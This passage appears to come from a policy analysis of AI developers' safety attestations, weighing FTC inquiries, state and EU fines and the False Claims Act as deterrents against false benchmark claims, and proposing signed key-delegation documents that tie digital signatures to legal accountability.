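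The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices without a special AI law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and had sent such demands to people at other AI companies (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. The Commission has not found that either company deceived anyone.

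An inquiry like this can still affect *p*, the chance of exposure, because investigators can compel documents that R could never obtain, such as D's internal test logs, which they could compare with its public attestation. A company can break the rule against deception without intending to, so even an honest error might count. A first case of deception usually ends in only an order to stop, and fines of more than $50,000 per violation become available if the company breaks that order.

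### Whether the maximum fines are large enough

The table applies the earlier condition for when lying is profitable, *G* > *p* × *L*, with the maximum fine as *L* and a 30% chance of exposure as *p*. The last column gives the largest gain for which the fine alone would make lying unprofitable.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, or RAISE Act on a first violation | $1 million | $300,000 |
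| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $900,000 |
| AI Act, misleading information, turnover of €1 billion | €10 million | €3 million |
| The same, turnover of €20 billion | €200 million | €60 million |
| AI Act, 3% maximum, turnover of €1 billion | €30 million | €9 million |
| The same, turnover of €20 billion | €600 million | €180 million |

The state fines are far too small to deter a $50 million lie by themselves. Even if exposure were certain, D would pay $1 million and keep $49 million. At a 30% chance of exposure, California would have to count 167 separate violations to deter the lie, and a developer publishes only a handful of reports a year. The European fines rise with turnover. At the same 30% chance, a fine of 1% of turnover outweighs a gain of €50 million only if turnover exceeds about €16.7 billion, and a fine of 3% does so only above about €5.6 billion. Neither the state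 nor the European fines would do much to deter a start-up that is about to win its first large contract.

Regulators rarely impose the maximum penalty, so deterrence is weaker than the table suggests. But *L* also includes lawsuits and lost customers. The state laws may deter D more through these losses than through their own penalties, because they require D to publish specific statements that anyone can later check against the facts.

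The False Claims Act ties the penalty to the size of the fraud, which suits the inequality better than a fixed maximum. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. If D's gain equals the government's loss, triple damages make lying unprofitable once the chance of exposure exceeds one third. Dyck and colleagues estimated that about a third of corporate frauds come to light, so even this penalty may be only just enough. Settlements often recover less than triple damages. LOGZONE's two contracts were worth about $680,000, according to 256 Today's *DOJ’s Huntsville cybersecurity settlement sends message to defense contractors*, and it paid about three quarters of that. With a settlement of that size and a 30% chance of exposure, a dishonest contractor could expect to profit if lying earned it more than about $152,000.

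Raising the chance of exposure is usually a better remedy than raising the penalty, since rerunning a tenth of benchmark B cut the loss needed to deter D by more than half. A law that pays whistleblowers or funds repeat tests could achieve more than one that multiplies SB 53's maximum penalty by ten.

SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, since penalties do little to correct honest errors. Without the exemption, cautious developers might publish as little as the law allows.

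### A person's signature and a key's signature

The chief executive's signature on the federal form and the server's signature on M's manifest are different kinds of signature. A legal signature shows that a person meant to commit to a document. Under American law, a typed name can be enough if the person intended it as a signature, and courts decide disputes using evidence about who typed the name and whether they had authority. A digital signature shows that somebody used a key, and D's build server can produce thousands of them overnight without human involvement.

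| | Authorized person's signature | Digital signature |
|---|---|---|
| What stands behind the statement | A person, and usually their company | A key |
| How it identifies the product | By name and version | By digest |
| After the product changes | May cover the new version | No longer matches |
| If someone alters the text | The parties may dispute what it was | Verification fails |
| If the statement is false | A court can impose a penalty | It still verifies |

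R would benefit from both the digest, which identifies the model D tested, and a continuing promise like the one in the federal form, which would oblige D to say so if the result turned out to be wrong.

European law already has a way to combine the two. A "qualified" electronic signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. A supervised provider verifies the signer's identity and issues a certificate, and a protected device holds the key. The AI Act requires the declaration of conformity to be machine-readable and lets the AI system's provider sign it by hand or electronically, so one file could be used both in court and at an admission gate.

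No executive will personally sign every test result that an automated pipeline produces. D could instead publish one document in which an authorized person accepts responsibility for what a particular key signs:

```
signed by     chief executive of D, with authority to bind D
key           D's test team, fingerprint 52fa...c8d1
D answers for results of benchmark B signed with this key
D excludes    statements that a model is safe for a given use
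corrections   D will publish any known error within 5 days
theft         D answers for signatures made before it
              publicly reports the key stolen
valid         January 1 to December 31, 2027
```

This is the restricted form of "speaks for" from the 1992 logic, with a legal commitment attached. It settles several questions that D and R would otherwise argue about after an incident, including who bears the loss if somebody steals the key. R should ask for such a document before its gate accepts D's signatures. If D refuses, R learns that D won't answer in court for statements it wants other people's software to act on.
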